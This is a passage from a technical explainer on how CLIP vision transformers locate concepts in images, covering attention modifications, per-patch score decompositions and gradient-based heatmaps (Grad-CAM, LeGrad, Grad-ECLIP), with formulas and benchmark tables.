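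OV-Stitcher also shares attention across crops, uses DINO features, and restricts attention with object masks from the segmentation model SAM 2. A language model writes about 15 extra descriptions per category, such as "a large asphalt road without pedestrians". Finally, OV-Stitcher gives each SAM 2 mask the most common label inside it. Without that last step, the ViT-B/16 average drops from 48.6 to 46.9.

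Grouping patches with DINO helps produce good outlines, but it weakens any conclusion about CLIP's own features. Suppose CLIP's values match "dog" in only 25 of the dog's 40 patches. If DINO groups all 40 and their average matches "dog", all 40 are marked as dog. The outline then shows that DINO can separate the dog from the lawn, but not that CLIP held anything about the dog in the other 15 patches. SC-CLIP's 42.4 is better evidence about CLIP, even though it is lower than OV-Stitcher's score.

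### Is the altered network still CLIP?

Li and colleagues present CLIP Surgery as a way to explain the original CLIP, since it uses only CLIP's own parameters. They argue that methods with fine-tuning or extra layers don't explain the original model. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) also uses CLIP Surgery for explanation, to attribute features to parts of an image. It replaces the text vector with the vector from a location encoder.

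The maps come from a computation that CLIP never performs, which is a reason to question what they show about the model. However, the weights and text space are unchanged, and CLIP Surgery also leaves the original path and its image–text score untouched. If an altered block makes the dog's patches match "dog" without help from another network, then CLIP's frozen weights and features were enough to produce that match.

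A map made by altering the last block's attention doesn't show why CLIP gave the picture its score. In that block, the CLS token uses its own query with the patches' keys and values. The weights $A_{ij}$ for a patch $i$ affect only that patch's final token, which CLIP discards. Replacing the patches' attention with value-value attention, a preference for neighbours or DINO's similarities therefore changes the "dog" map but leaves the image vector and its similarity to "dog" exactly the same. SCLIP also produces good maps with random matrices, so a good map needn't depend on the attention that CLIP learned.

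MaskCLIP stays closest to the original computation because it uses the same values that the CLS token combines. But it leaves out the CLS token's attention weights on the patches, so a lawn patch whose value matches "dog" can be bright on the map even if it contributed almost nothing to the CLS token.

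## How much does each patch contribute to the image–text score?

Multiplying MaskCLIP's patch values by the CLS token's attention weights gives a map of how much each patch adds to CLIP's image–text score in the last block. Gandelsman and colleagues calculated these contributions for all layers at once, without changing CLIP's computation.

### Splitting the score into patch terms

Each attention block and MLP adds its output to the CLS token, so the token's final state is a sum:

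$$z_0^{12} = z_0^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{12} \mathrm{MSA}_0^l + \sum_{l=1}^{12} \mathrm{MLP}_0^l$$

The subscript 0 marks the update to the CLS token. Each attention update is itself a sum over heads and tokens. If $W^{l,h}$ is the product of the output and value matrices of head $h$ in layer $l$, then

$$\mathrm{MSA}_0^l = \sum_h \sum_{i=0}^{196} x_{i,l,h}, \qquad x_{i,l,h} = a_{0i}^{l,h}\, W^{l,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1})$$

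Here $a_{0i}^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to token $i$. The formula omits bias terms, which add the same vector for every image. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 197 tokens, so the sum has 28,368 terms. Multiplying a term by $P$ gives $c_{i,l,h} = P x_{i,l,h}$, a vector in the joint space, where we can take its dot product with $t$. Summing these vectors over all tokens gives the contribution of one head, and summing them over all heads and layers gives the contribution of one patch.

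The final layer normalisation comes between the sum and $P$, and it isn't linear, because it divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$ that depends on the whole CLS token. But once the encoder has processed the image, $\sigma$ is a known number. If we hold it fixed, the normalisation acts on each term separately, and patch $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_l \sum_h a_{0i}^{l,h} \,\big\langle v_t,\; W^{l,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1}) \big\rangle$$

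This score uses the same residual-stream direction for "dog", $v_t$, as the direct readout, but compares it with what an attention head adds to the CLS token from the patch, rather than with the patch token itself. It also uses the same $\sigma$ for every patch, so the scores are in the same proportions as the patches' contributions to the CLS token.

Suppose a dog patch gets an attention weight of 0.02 in some head, and its transformed value scores 3 for "dog" after division by $\sigma$. The patch contributes 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. A lawn patch that scores 4 but gets a weight of 0.001 contributes only 0.004, so it's dark on a map of contributions even though it would be brighter than the dog on a map of the values. A wall patch that scores −1 with a weight of 0.05 contributes −0.05, which lowers the match with "dog".

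The dot product of $v$ and $t$ equals the sum of the patch scores plus contributions from the CLS token's starting vector, the MLPs, the CLS token's attention to itself and the constant shift in the normalisation. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also keeps the starting vector and the MLPs as a separate remainder.

The normalisation can be divided among the terms in more than one way. Gandelsman and colleagues include the scaling in $P$ and split the rest, including the subtraction of the CLS token's mean, equally among the terms. *From Weights to Concepts* instead removes the mean from each head's output matrix, so every term is centred, as in the formula for $s_i$. Both methods give the same total, but they can give somewhat different scores to a patch whose terms have an unusually large mean.

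### The last four attention layers

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the final CLS token, excluding its influence through later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues measured direct effects in three OpenCLIP models by replacing a component's contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation images. If accuracy barely falls, the contribution was nearly the same for every image or didn't matter for classification.

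Replacing the contributions of all MLPs lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% for ViT-L/14 and from 70.22% to 67.04% for ViT-B/16. Replacing those of the attention layers before the last four also had little effect, but extending the replacement into those four lowered accuracy sharply. Without the CLS token's attention to itself, ViT-L/14 still reached 74.38%. So most of the direct information that CLIP uses to tell ImageNet classes apart comes from the patch terms of the last four attention layers.

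The MLPs can still be important because they also update the patch tokens that the late attention layers take as input. The experiment leaves those updates in place.

### Testing the map on outlines

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the patch scores as a heatmap on ImageNet-Segmentation, which has object outlines for 4,276 ImageNet images. They computed a map for each image's class, thresholded it to separate object from background, and compared the result with the outline. The map reached 54.50 mIoU. The best earlier method in the comparison, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), reached 47.47, and the raw attention weights reached 43.83. The gain over raw attention suggests that a patch's content matters as well as its attention weight.

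Before applying the threshold, they subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes. Because the scores are linear in the text vector, this is the same as subtracting the average text vector from $t$, the correction described earlier for patches that resemble every text. Two specific texts can be compared in the same way. Subtracting the map for "wolf" from the map for "dog" shows which patches contribute more to one score than to the other. This is often a more useful explanation than a single map, since CLIP classifies by comparing similarities.

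The benchmark is fairly easy in one respect, because the map only has to separate an object of a known class from everything else. It doesn't have to label the lawn, the fence and the sky separately.

### What individual heads add

The terms can also show what kind of content each head supplies. TextSpan, an algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues, describes a head in words, using the head's contributions for many images and a pool of 3,498 descriptions, most of them generated by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose text vector points in the direction where the contributions vary most between images, removes that direction, and repeats.

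In ViT-L/14, one head in the last layer got descriptions such as "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen", so it seems to respond to quantity. Descriptions for other heads in the last four layers mostly concern colours, shapes or places. With 60 descriptions per head, the text directions kept most of the useful content. Restricting all 64 late heads to those directions, and averaging out everything else, still gave 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet.

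Splitting a head's contribution by patch gives a map for that head. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, a head associated with places responded most to "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches on the tower contributed most to that match. Unlike the total map, these maps can distinguish the parts of an image that matter for place from those that matter for colour.

However, many heads have no clear role. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) used ChatGPT to label each head from its top five descriptions, then measured the head's consistency by counting how many of those descriptions three language models all judged to fit the label. One head labelled "Professions" had descriptions of Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race and a leg. Switching off the most consistent heads usually did more damage than switching off the least consistent ones. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy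 on the CIFAR-100 image set fell from 68.2% to 51.7% without the most consistent heads, and to 65.4% without the least consistent ones. But in a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data, switching off the least consistent heads did more damage on CIFAR-10, so a head can matter even if its descriptions make no sense together.

The Waterbirds experiment mentioned earlier tests TextSpan's labels, because Gandelsman and colleagues used them to choose which heads to average out. In ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst-performing group, land birds on water backgrounds, rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Accuracy on water birds over water fell only from 93.1% to 92.1%.

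Part of this gain may not be specific to location heads, because removing ten random heads also raised worst-group accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The advantage over random removal was smaller in ViT-B/16, where removing location heads gave 57.5% and removing random heads gave 52.3%. In the larger ViT-H/14, removing location heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

*From Weights to Concepts* repeated the test on ViT-L/14, setting the location heads' contributions to zero instead of to their averages. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 68.0%. The paper then used singular value decomposition to split each matrix $W^{l,h}$ into 64 pairs of directions, one that the head reads from a token and one that it writes to the CLS token. A language model judged which of the 4,096 pairs in the last four layers concerned backgrounds. Removing only those pairs raised worst-group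 accuracy to 70.6%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 45.1% on average. Background content therefore enters the score through these terms, but removing whole heads isolates it only coarsely.

### Following local content through the last block

Liu and colleagues asked in July 2026 whether the contributions could also serve as patch features. For each layer of OpenAI's CLIP, they summed a patch's terms over the heads and projected the result into the joint space. They then ran the two tests described earlier on COCO objects, naming the object inside a hand-drawn box and checking whether the highest-scoring patch for a category lies inside the box.

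| Patch feature | ViT-B/16, named correctly | ViT-B/16, top patch in box | ViT-L/14, named correctly | ViT-L/14, top patch in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 11.3% | 19.9% | 8.7% | 14.0% |
| Value in the last block | 8.4% | 21.8% | 7.4% | 26.4% |
| Contribution, fourth block from the end | 7.9% | 38.4% | 35.8% | 60.8% |
| Contribution, third from the end | 25.5% | 60.9% | 32.9% | 60.9% |
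| Contribution, second from the end | 37.0% | 62.7% | 42.8% | 64.9% |
| Contribution, last block | 43.1% | 65.7% | 47.1% | 68.9% |

In ViT-B/16, final patch tokens point inside the box in 19.9% of cases, while last-block contributions do so in 65.7%. The information that locates the dog is therefore available in the last block, but its output patch tokens don't show it clearly.

The loss happens within the block. At its input, the highest-scoring patch lies in the box 15.7% of the time. This share rises to 48.9% at the ordinary attention output, then falls to 19.2% when the residual stream is added. The drop matches the fall in naming accuracy reported earlier, from 35.7% to 15.1%. A further test confirms that the last MLP isn't the main cause. When Liu and colleagues replaced its output at every patch with the average over all patches, naming accuracy barely changed, at 10.6%.

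The contributions avoid this problem because they contain no residual stream. Each patch's contribution also contains only that patch's own value vectors, weighted by the CLS token's attention, whereas the ordinary attention output at a patch mixes values from the whole image.

The weights improve naming partly by changing how much each head adds to a patch's contribution. With only one head, the contribution and the value would have the same cosine similarity to "dog", because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. With several heads, different weights can change the direction of the sum. Suppose one head's value for a dog patch is $(1, 0)$, where the first coordinate is the "dog" direction, and another head's value is $(0, 3)$. Their plain sum, $(1, 3)$, has a cosine similarity of 0.32 to "dog". If the CLS token gives the patch a weight of 0.04 in the first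 head and 0.005 in the second, the sum becomes $(0.04, 0.015)$ and the similarity rises to 0.94. Patches with larger weights also count for more when the naming test averages over a box.

The layer that best preserves local content is not necessarily the easiest to interpret using text. In ViT-B/16, the fourth block from the end is layer 9, just before visual discriminability declines steeply. Zhou and colleagues found that some of the heads that separate patches best are even earlier, such as the eleventh head of layer 6. Yet labeling boxes from layer 9's contributions gives the correct name for only 7.9% of them, compared with 43.1% for layer 12, whose input tokens are harder to tell apart.

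This low figure measures only how much of what layer 9's heads add to the CLS token matches the text directly. As with the direct readout, the layer may still contain information about the dog. The fourth-to-last block is weak only in the smaller model. In ViT-L/14, the patch with the highest-scoring contribution from that block is already inside the box in 60.8% of cases.

### Using contributions to segment

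The contributions do less well when every pixel needs a label. On the five segmentation datasets without a background category, the last block's contributions in ViT-B/16 average 25.6 mIoU. The final patch tokens average 11.9, and contributions from the two blocks before the last average 20.4 and 16.5. The last block's plain values score slightly higher than its contributions, at 26.3.

The difference between the tests may explain this. Pointing requires only one correct patch for an object known to be in the picture. Segmentation also requires labeling areas of road and sky correctly, and these may have little effect on the CLS token. The mixture of heads that works for the main object may not work for those areas.

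TraceCLIP therefore uses the contributions as a guide for averaging. It gives each patch a preliminary label and a confidence, then treats the patches as points on a grid. A step between neighbours $i$ and $j$ costs

$$w_{ij} = 1 + \beta\, m_{ij} \min(p_i, p_j)$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the confidences, and $\beta$ is a fixed setting, equal to 1 in the experiments. Crossing from a patch labelled "dog" with confidence 0.9 to one labelled "grass" with confidence 0.8 costs 1.8, while a step within the dog costs 1. The length $D_{ij}$ of the shortest path between two patches then sets a weight proportional to $\exp(-D_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ now controls how far the averaging reaches. TraceCLIP combines this weight with query-query attention and uses the result to average the last block's values.

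The path weights alone score 30.1. The combination scores 39.8, 2.3 points more than query-query attention alone, so the contributions help somewhat by keeping labels from spreading across likely boundaries. The resulting map is no longer a breakdown of CLIP's score, because it uses weights that were not part of the CLS token's update.

### Other image encoders

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) applies the same idea to CLIP's convolutional version. That model's last layer pools the grid of image features with attention, and no residual connection or MLP follows. The terms from this layer therefore account for the whole image vector, whereas the corresponding terms in a vision transformer leave a remainder.

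On Pascal Context, maps built from the heads' contributions reached 24.7 mIoU, compared with 22.8 for MaskCLIP and 22.2 for self-self attention in the same network. Multiplying each head's map by the activation map of a matching neuron raised this to 26.2. The convolutional CLIP has its own outlier problem. Its CLS token always attends very strongly to the last image position, so a bright spot there may reflect the position more than the content.

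Encoders trained without text need an extra step, because their contributions don't lie in CLIP's joint space. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, provide it in two parts. RepDecompose works backwards from the encoder's output through its linear operations and splits the output into a contribution from each head and MLP. CompAlign then learns a linear map $f_k$ for each component $k$, so that the mapped contributions add up to a vector that points in the same direction as CLIP's vector for the same image:

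$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_k f_k(c_k),\, v\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_k \lVert f_k^\top f_k - I \rVert_F$$

Here $c_k$ is the contribution of component $k$. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could shrink a head's main feature and magnify a minor one, so a head that mostly responds to shape would look as if it responded to texture. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the maps preserve the order of lengths within and across components only if they are all rotations or reflections with the same scaling.

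The maps were tested on DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, whose own classifier provides reference descriptions for each component. A single map for all components recovered 8% of those descriptions. Separate maps recovered 15.5%, and adding the rotation penalty raised this to 18.5%. Most descriptions still don't match exactly, so the names of individual components are rough.

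Because each $f_k$ is linear, it can map a component's contribution token by token, and the results add up to the component's total. On a segmentation test with ImageNet classes, heatmaps of these results reached 52.9 mIoU for DeiT and 48.6 for DINO, compared with 47.9 and 45.4 for the method of Chefer and colleagues. But the loss compares only whole-image vectors, so a good fit on images doesn't guarantee a correct reading of single tokens, as with the learned maps for intermediate layers.

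The choice of layers also depends on the encoder. When Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged out layers one by one from the last, accuracy quickly fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. In models trained on ImageNet, such as DeiT, it fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been averaged out. Summing only the last four layers is therefore a reasonable shortcut for CLIP, but it could miss much of the direct effect in DeiT.

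### What the direct terms leave out

The patch terms are computed with the attention weights and $\sigma$ held fixed, so $s_i$ does not measure how much the score would fall if the patch were removed. If the dog's patches hold 80% of a head's attention weight, removing them would multiply the weight on every remaining token by five, because the weights must still sum to one, and the lawn would contribute more than before.

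Each term is also attributed to the position the CLS token read from, even if attention in earlier layers moved the content there from another position. Balasubramanian and colleagues note the same limit in their decomposition, where the token in each term is an input to the component, not a patch of the original image. Their algorithm could in principle trace content back through earlier components, but the number of paths grows too quickly for this to be practical.

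Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed one such step. An MLP neuron that fires at a patch changes that patch's token, and later attention heads carry the change to the CLS token. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, this adds

$$\phi_n^l = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{12} \sum_h \sum_{i=0}^{N} p_i^{l,n}\, a_{0i}^{l',h}\, P\, W^{l',h}\, w^{l,n}$$

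to the image vector, ignoring normalisation. Here $N$ is the number of patches, $p_i^{l,n}$ is the neuron's activation at token $i$, and $w^{l,n}$ is the vector it writes. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, these effects mattered most in layers 8 to 10, although the MLPs' direct effects are close to constant. The two facts fit together, since the late attention layers read what those MLPs wrote into the patches.

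The paper also shows that removing a component can have a different effect than the sum of its contributions would predict. Replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Accuracy was 52.3% when the neurons' activations were replaced with their averages instead, which allowed later layers to respond to the change. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to self-repair, in which later layers partly make up for what is missing.

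Unlike the methods above, *SAP-ViT* (2026), a classifier for medical images, tries to trace a token's content back to the pixels it came from. For an influential token in the final layer, a separate trained module estimates what the token contains beyond its own input patch, then compares that estimate with every input patch. A high match shows only that an input patch resembles the added content. Two similar patches of lawn would both match, even if only one had contributed to the token.

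## How do gradients locate a concept across layers?

A patch can also raise CLIP's image–text score indirectly, by changing a neighbouring patch that the CLS token attends to in a later layer. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, adds up all such effects at once. To make a heatmap, the pass starts from the image–text score instead of the loss and leaves the weights fixed.

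### Carrying the text vector back

Let $S = \cos(v, t)$. Its gradient with respect to the image vector is

$$u = \frac{\partial S}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{\lVert v\rVert}\left(\frac{t}{\lVert t\rVert} - S\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

This is the text direction minus its component along $v$, because lengthening $v$ doesn't change a cosine. By the chain rule, the gradient for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

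$$g_i^l = \left(\frac{\partial z_0^{12}}{\partial z_i^l}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial z_0^{12}}\right)^{\!\top} u$$

The factor next to $u$ maps the text direction back through $P$ and the final normalisation, much as the direct readout does to obtain $v_t$. The other factor maps the result back through every layer after $l$ to patch $i$. If that patch's token changes by a small $\delta$, the score changes by about $\langle g_i^l, \delta\rangle$.

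The vector $v_t$ is the same for every image, layer and patch, but $g_i^l$ depends on all three. In the earlier example, a direction $f$ at layer 4 represents fur and is perpendicular to $v_t$, so the direct readout gives a furry patch a score of zero. Suppose the MLP in layer 9 adds 2 units of dog content for each unit of $f$, layer 12 passes 2% of that content to the CLS token, and each unit in the CLS token raises $S$ by 0.1. The gradient at layer 4 then has a component of 2 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.004 along $f$, so it detects the fur.

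The gradient also accounts for changes in attention, whereas the patch contributions treat attention as fixed. If a change to a patch token makes its key match the CLS token's query better, the CLS token attends more to that patch.

### Where the gradient is zero

As in training, the patch tokens that leave layer 12 get no gradient:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i^{12}} = 0 \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 196$$

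A program that computes these gradients gets zeros rather than an error message. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in an ImageNet classifier, where maps that used the last layer's patch gradients could be nearly blank.

A method can instead use an earlier layer, or the parts of layer 12 that affect the CLS token. Those parts are the normalised patch tokens entering the attention block, their keys and values, and the CLS token's attention weights on them.

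At the output of layer 11, multiplying each patch token by its own gradient gives an empty map, even though the gradients themselves aren't zero. These tokens reach the CLS token only through layer 12's normalisation, which cancels any change in their length. Shrinking one of them therefore leaves $S$ unchanged, so $\langle g_i^{11}, z_i^{11}\rangle = 0$ for every patch, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the normalisation. Taking both the token and its gradient after the normalisation avoids the problem.

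### Grad-CAM on tokens

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks, in which each channel is a map of one visual pattern across the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative results to zero because those regions probably belong to other categories. For a vision transformer, the 768 entries of a token take the place of the channels:

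$$w = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} g_i^l, \qquad s_i = \max\big(0, \langle w, z_i^l\rangle\big)$$

Grad-CAM is a linear readout whose direction, $w$, depends on the image and the text. All patches share $w$, so a lawn patch that the CLS token doesn't attend to can still score high if it resembles patches that matter. At layer 11, a patch's score comes entirely from the gradients of other tokens.

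"Grad-CAM on a ViT" can refer to many methods, because a user has to choose the layer, the place within the layer, and whether the weights come from the patches' gradients or the CLS token's. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible combinations for one ViT-B/16, and some of their example maps looked almost inverted. Of the 175 papers they examined, 101 cited only Grad-CAM methods made for convolutional networks, while 26 justified their version or cited work that did.

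Middle layers tend to work best. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) reports the best Grad-CAM results at layer 8 of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) takes its gradients at the fourth block from the end, which would be layer 9 in a 12-layer model. At that depth the tokens still hold much of their own content, and the gradient links them to the text, which a direct readout does not do.

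### Following attention through the layers

The method in Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, uses gradients of the attention weights. In one head, token $i$ receives $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, so

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{ij}} = \Big\langle \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_i},\, A_{ij} v_j \Big\rangle$$

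This measures how much the content that token $i$ takes from token $j$ helps the score. For the CLS token in the last layer, it is close to the patch contribution of the previous section, with a gradient in place of $v_t$. The method sets negative products to zero and averages over heads:

$$\bar{A}^l = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} \max\Big(0,\; A^{l,h} \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^{l,h}}\Big)$$

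It then starts from $R = I$, because each token initially contains only itself, and applies $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^l R$ from the first layer to the last. The CLS token's row of $R$ is the heatmap. With two layers,

$$R = I + \bar{A}^1 + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^2\bar{A}^1$$

The last term accounts for content that moved twice. If a grass token takes 0.1 from a dog patch in layer 1 and the CLS token takes 0.2 from the grass token in layer 2, the dog patch gets 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 through this term. A contribution map would credit only the grass position. This method still gives the grass position 0.2 through $\bar{A}^2$, so it only partly corrects the credit.

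Because the products include the attention weights, this method's maps also show the bright background spots that outlier tokens cause, as Bousselham and colleagues observed.

### LeGrad

LeGrad drops the attention weights and uses the positive gradients alone. For each layer, it averages all 197 tokens and compares the average with the text vector to get a score $s^l$. It then computes how $s^l$ depends on that same layer's attention:

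$$E_j = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{l=1}^{12} \frac{1}{12 \cdot 197} \sum_{h}\sum_{i} \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A_{ij}^{l,h}}\Big)$$

The gradient for $A_{ij}$ is $\langle \partial s^l/\partial o_i, v_j\rangle$, so a patch appears bright if its value vector would raise the score when other tokens attend to it. This is similar to how MaskCLIP uses value vectors, but applied in every layer.

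LeGrad includes every token in its average, so it avoids the zero-gradient problem. But each gradient passes through only one layer, so LeGrad doesn't carry the text vector back from CLIP's output. It explains twelve substitute scores rather than $S$.

Bousselham and colleagues tested OpenCLIP models on ImageNet-Segmentation and on 36,702 OpenImages V7 pictures. The OpenImages pictures cover 5,827 classes, and people marked individual points in them as on or off the object. The "patch contributions" row gives the LeGrad paper's results for the method of Gandelsman and colleagues.

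| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation mIoU, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-Segmentation average precision, ViT-B/16 | OpenImages point mIoU, ViT-B/16 | OpenImages point mIoU, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 70.3 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 47.5 | 78.3 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Patch contributions | 40.3 | 81.4 | 9.4 | 21.7 |
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 82.5 | 48.4 | 47.7 |

The large leads in mIoU depend partly on the threshold. Both tests count a pixel as part of the object if its rescaled score exceeds 0.5, which lowers the mIoU of maps with a few very bright patches. On average precision, which depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, LeGrad beats the patch contributions by about one point.

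Which layers are useful depends on the model. In a deletion test, ViT-B/16 did best with few layers, while larger models did better with more. The last layer adds the most to the map in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but the second-to-last layer adds the most in MetaCLIP, a model of the same size trained on different data. "Person" also draws more on middle layers than most classes do. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that this is because people are so common in the training data that the model recognises them early.

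### Grad-ECLIP

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, work inside the last attention block. They approximate the score as a weighted sum of the entries of $o_0$, the attention output for the CLS token, with the gradient as the weights. Since $o_0$ is itself a weighted sum of values, each patch gets its own term:

$$w = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_0}, \qquad H_i = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i \langle w, v_i\rangle\big)$$

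The channel weights $w$ measure which entries matter for this text, and the spatial weight $\lambda_i$ measures how much the CLS token attends to the patch. If $\lambda_i$ were the ordinary attention weight, $H_i$ would be nearly the positive part of the patch's contribution in that block. But Zhao and colleagues found softmax attention so concentrated that the maps showed little more than the attention, so they instead rescale the query–key products to run from 0 to 1. For scaled products of 8, 6 and 2, softmax gives weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, while rescaling gives 1, 0.67 and 0. The rescaled maps show more of the object, but their terms no longer add up to the patches' total contribution in that block.

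On 12,419 outlined ImageNet images, ViT-B/16 gave these results:

| Method | Brightest point on the object | Average precision | Mask overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.5% | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 47.1% | 40.7 | 8.9 |
| MaskCLIP | 40.4% | 45.6 | 24.8 |
| CLIP Surgery | 57.6% | 46.1 | 34.7 |
| Grad-ECLIP, all $\lambda_i = 1$ | 83.6% | 51.6 | 33.1 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 89.0% | 56.6 | 28.7 |

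The channel weights contribute most to locating the concept. The spatial weights remove noise from the background but also darken parts of the object, which lowers the overlap.

Adding earlier layers made Grad-ECLIP's image maps worse. On COCO image retrieval, a score that combines deletion and insertion tests fell from 0.033 with the last layer alone to −0.044 with the last four and −0.183 with the last eight. So both newer methods gain by avoiding a long backward path, LeGrad by staying within each layer and Grad-ECLIP by stopping at the last attention block. Neither makes much use of the indirect effects that gradients can in principle capture.

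*Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) objects that the method replaces the attention layer's 12 heads with a single head, which changes the model it is supposed to explain. Zhao and colleagues use a single head because the map with all 12 also highlights some of the object's surroundings. If CLIP's score depends on those surroundings, the single-head map omits part of the explanation.

### Results since 2025

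Grad-ECLIP is usually the strongest gradient method in deletion tests, but masking can do better. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) introduced CCI, the method mentioned earlier that masks clusters of patches, in *Concept Regions Matter*. When they deleted the pixels brightest in each heatmap first on ImageNet, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.181 for CCI, 0.246 for Grad-ECLIP, 0.336 for the method of Chefer and colleagues and 0.342 for Grad-CAM.

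*PCLM* found a very different order in October 2026 for objects that cover less than 5% of the picture. The figures are average precision with OpenAI's ViT-B/16:

| Method | VOC | COCO | ADE20K | Oxford-IIIT Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCI | 11.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 47.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 23.8 | 18.9 | 19.1 | 13.5 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 35.9 | 22.5 | 20.9 | 73.1 |
| CLIP Surgery | 37.1 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 63.2 |
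| LeGrad, last two blocks | 43.0 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 81.8 |

CCI probably scores low because its clusters are too large for objects this small. It divides 196 patches into seven clusters, an average of 28 patches each, while such an object covers fewer than 10. LeGrad's lead depends on processing the whole image at once. When *PCLM* ran the methods on nine enlarged windows and combined the maps, LeGrad fell to 34.2 on VOC, while CLIP Surgery rose to 50.8 and Grad-ECLIP to 45.8.

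Gradient maps can also do worse in larger models. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that Grad-ECLIP's brightest point falls on the object in 86.6% of ImageNet images with a ViT-B/16 but only 49.1% with a ViT-L/16. LIMA, which treats the model as a black box, scores 82.4% and 83.4% for the same two models. This suggests that the larger model relies on the object about as much as the smaller one, and that the drop comes from the gradient map.

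Grad-ECLIP maps have also proved useful as training labels. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues used them to fine-tune CLIP to match phrases to image regions. In one test, zero-shot accuracy was 57.8% with Grad-ECLIP maps, 54.2% with Grad-CAM maps, and 42.9% with fine-tuning on whole images alone.

### Objections and replies

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the "dog" score rises with fur content up to 1 unit and then stays flat, and the photograph contains 3 units. The gradient is zero, although removing the dog would lower the score. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) lists this problem, called saturation, among Grad-CAM's limits. In CLIP, saturation is more likely to come from the encoder's attention and MLPs than from the final cosine, because the length of $u$ is proportional to $\sqrt{1 - S^2}$, which is still 0.97 at a typical similarity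 of 0.25.

Gradients can also be noisy. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) attributes this to the way a transformer layer's effective weights depend on its input. It writes a layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $L(X)$ is the linear operation the layer applies to $X$. The derivative has one term for $L(X)$ itself and another for how $L(X)$ changes with the input. As a one-dimensional example, let $L(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Near $x = 1$, $L(x)$ stays within 0.01 of 1, but the second term swings between about −10 and 10.

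DAVE drops the second term and averages the rest over 50 slightly rotated and perturbed copies of the image. On an ImageNet ViT-B/16, the brightest point of DAVE's map lies on the object in 60.2% of cases, compared with 47.7% for LeGrad. LeGrad puts slightly more of its map inside the object's box (80.1% compared with 78.6%). Wróbel and colleagues tested classifiers, not CLIP.

A gradient map needs another backward pass for each new text, while a forward-only map needs only one more dot product per patch. In practice the backward pass can be short. Grad-ECLIP takes 0.017 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 0.012 for MaskCLIP. Because the gradient is linear in the normalised text vector, 512 backward passes per image would be enough for any number of texts.

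The more basic objection is that gradients find whatever affects the score, which may not match the text. Grad-ECLIP highlighted a horse for "white horse" in a picture where none of the horses were white. It also highlighted upright sticks in the snow for "standing". The medical examples in *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* use text that names the correct class even when the model predicted another, so a highlighted tumour doesn't mean that the model diagnosed one.

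Zhao and colleagues reply that an explanation should show what moves the score. A map of patch similarities can highlight features that CLIP never used for its score, and they treat accurate outlines as separate from faithfulness. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Grad-ECLIP's maps changed visibly as the researchers randomised more of the model's weights, so the maps don't just trace edges in the picture.

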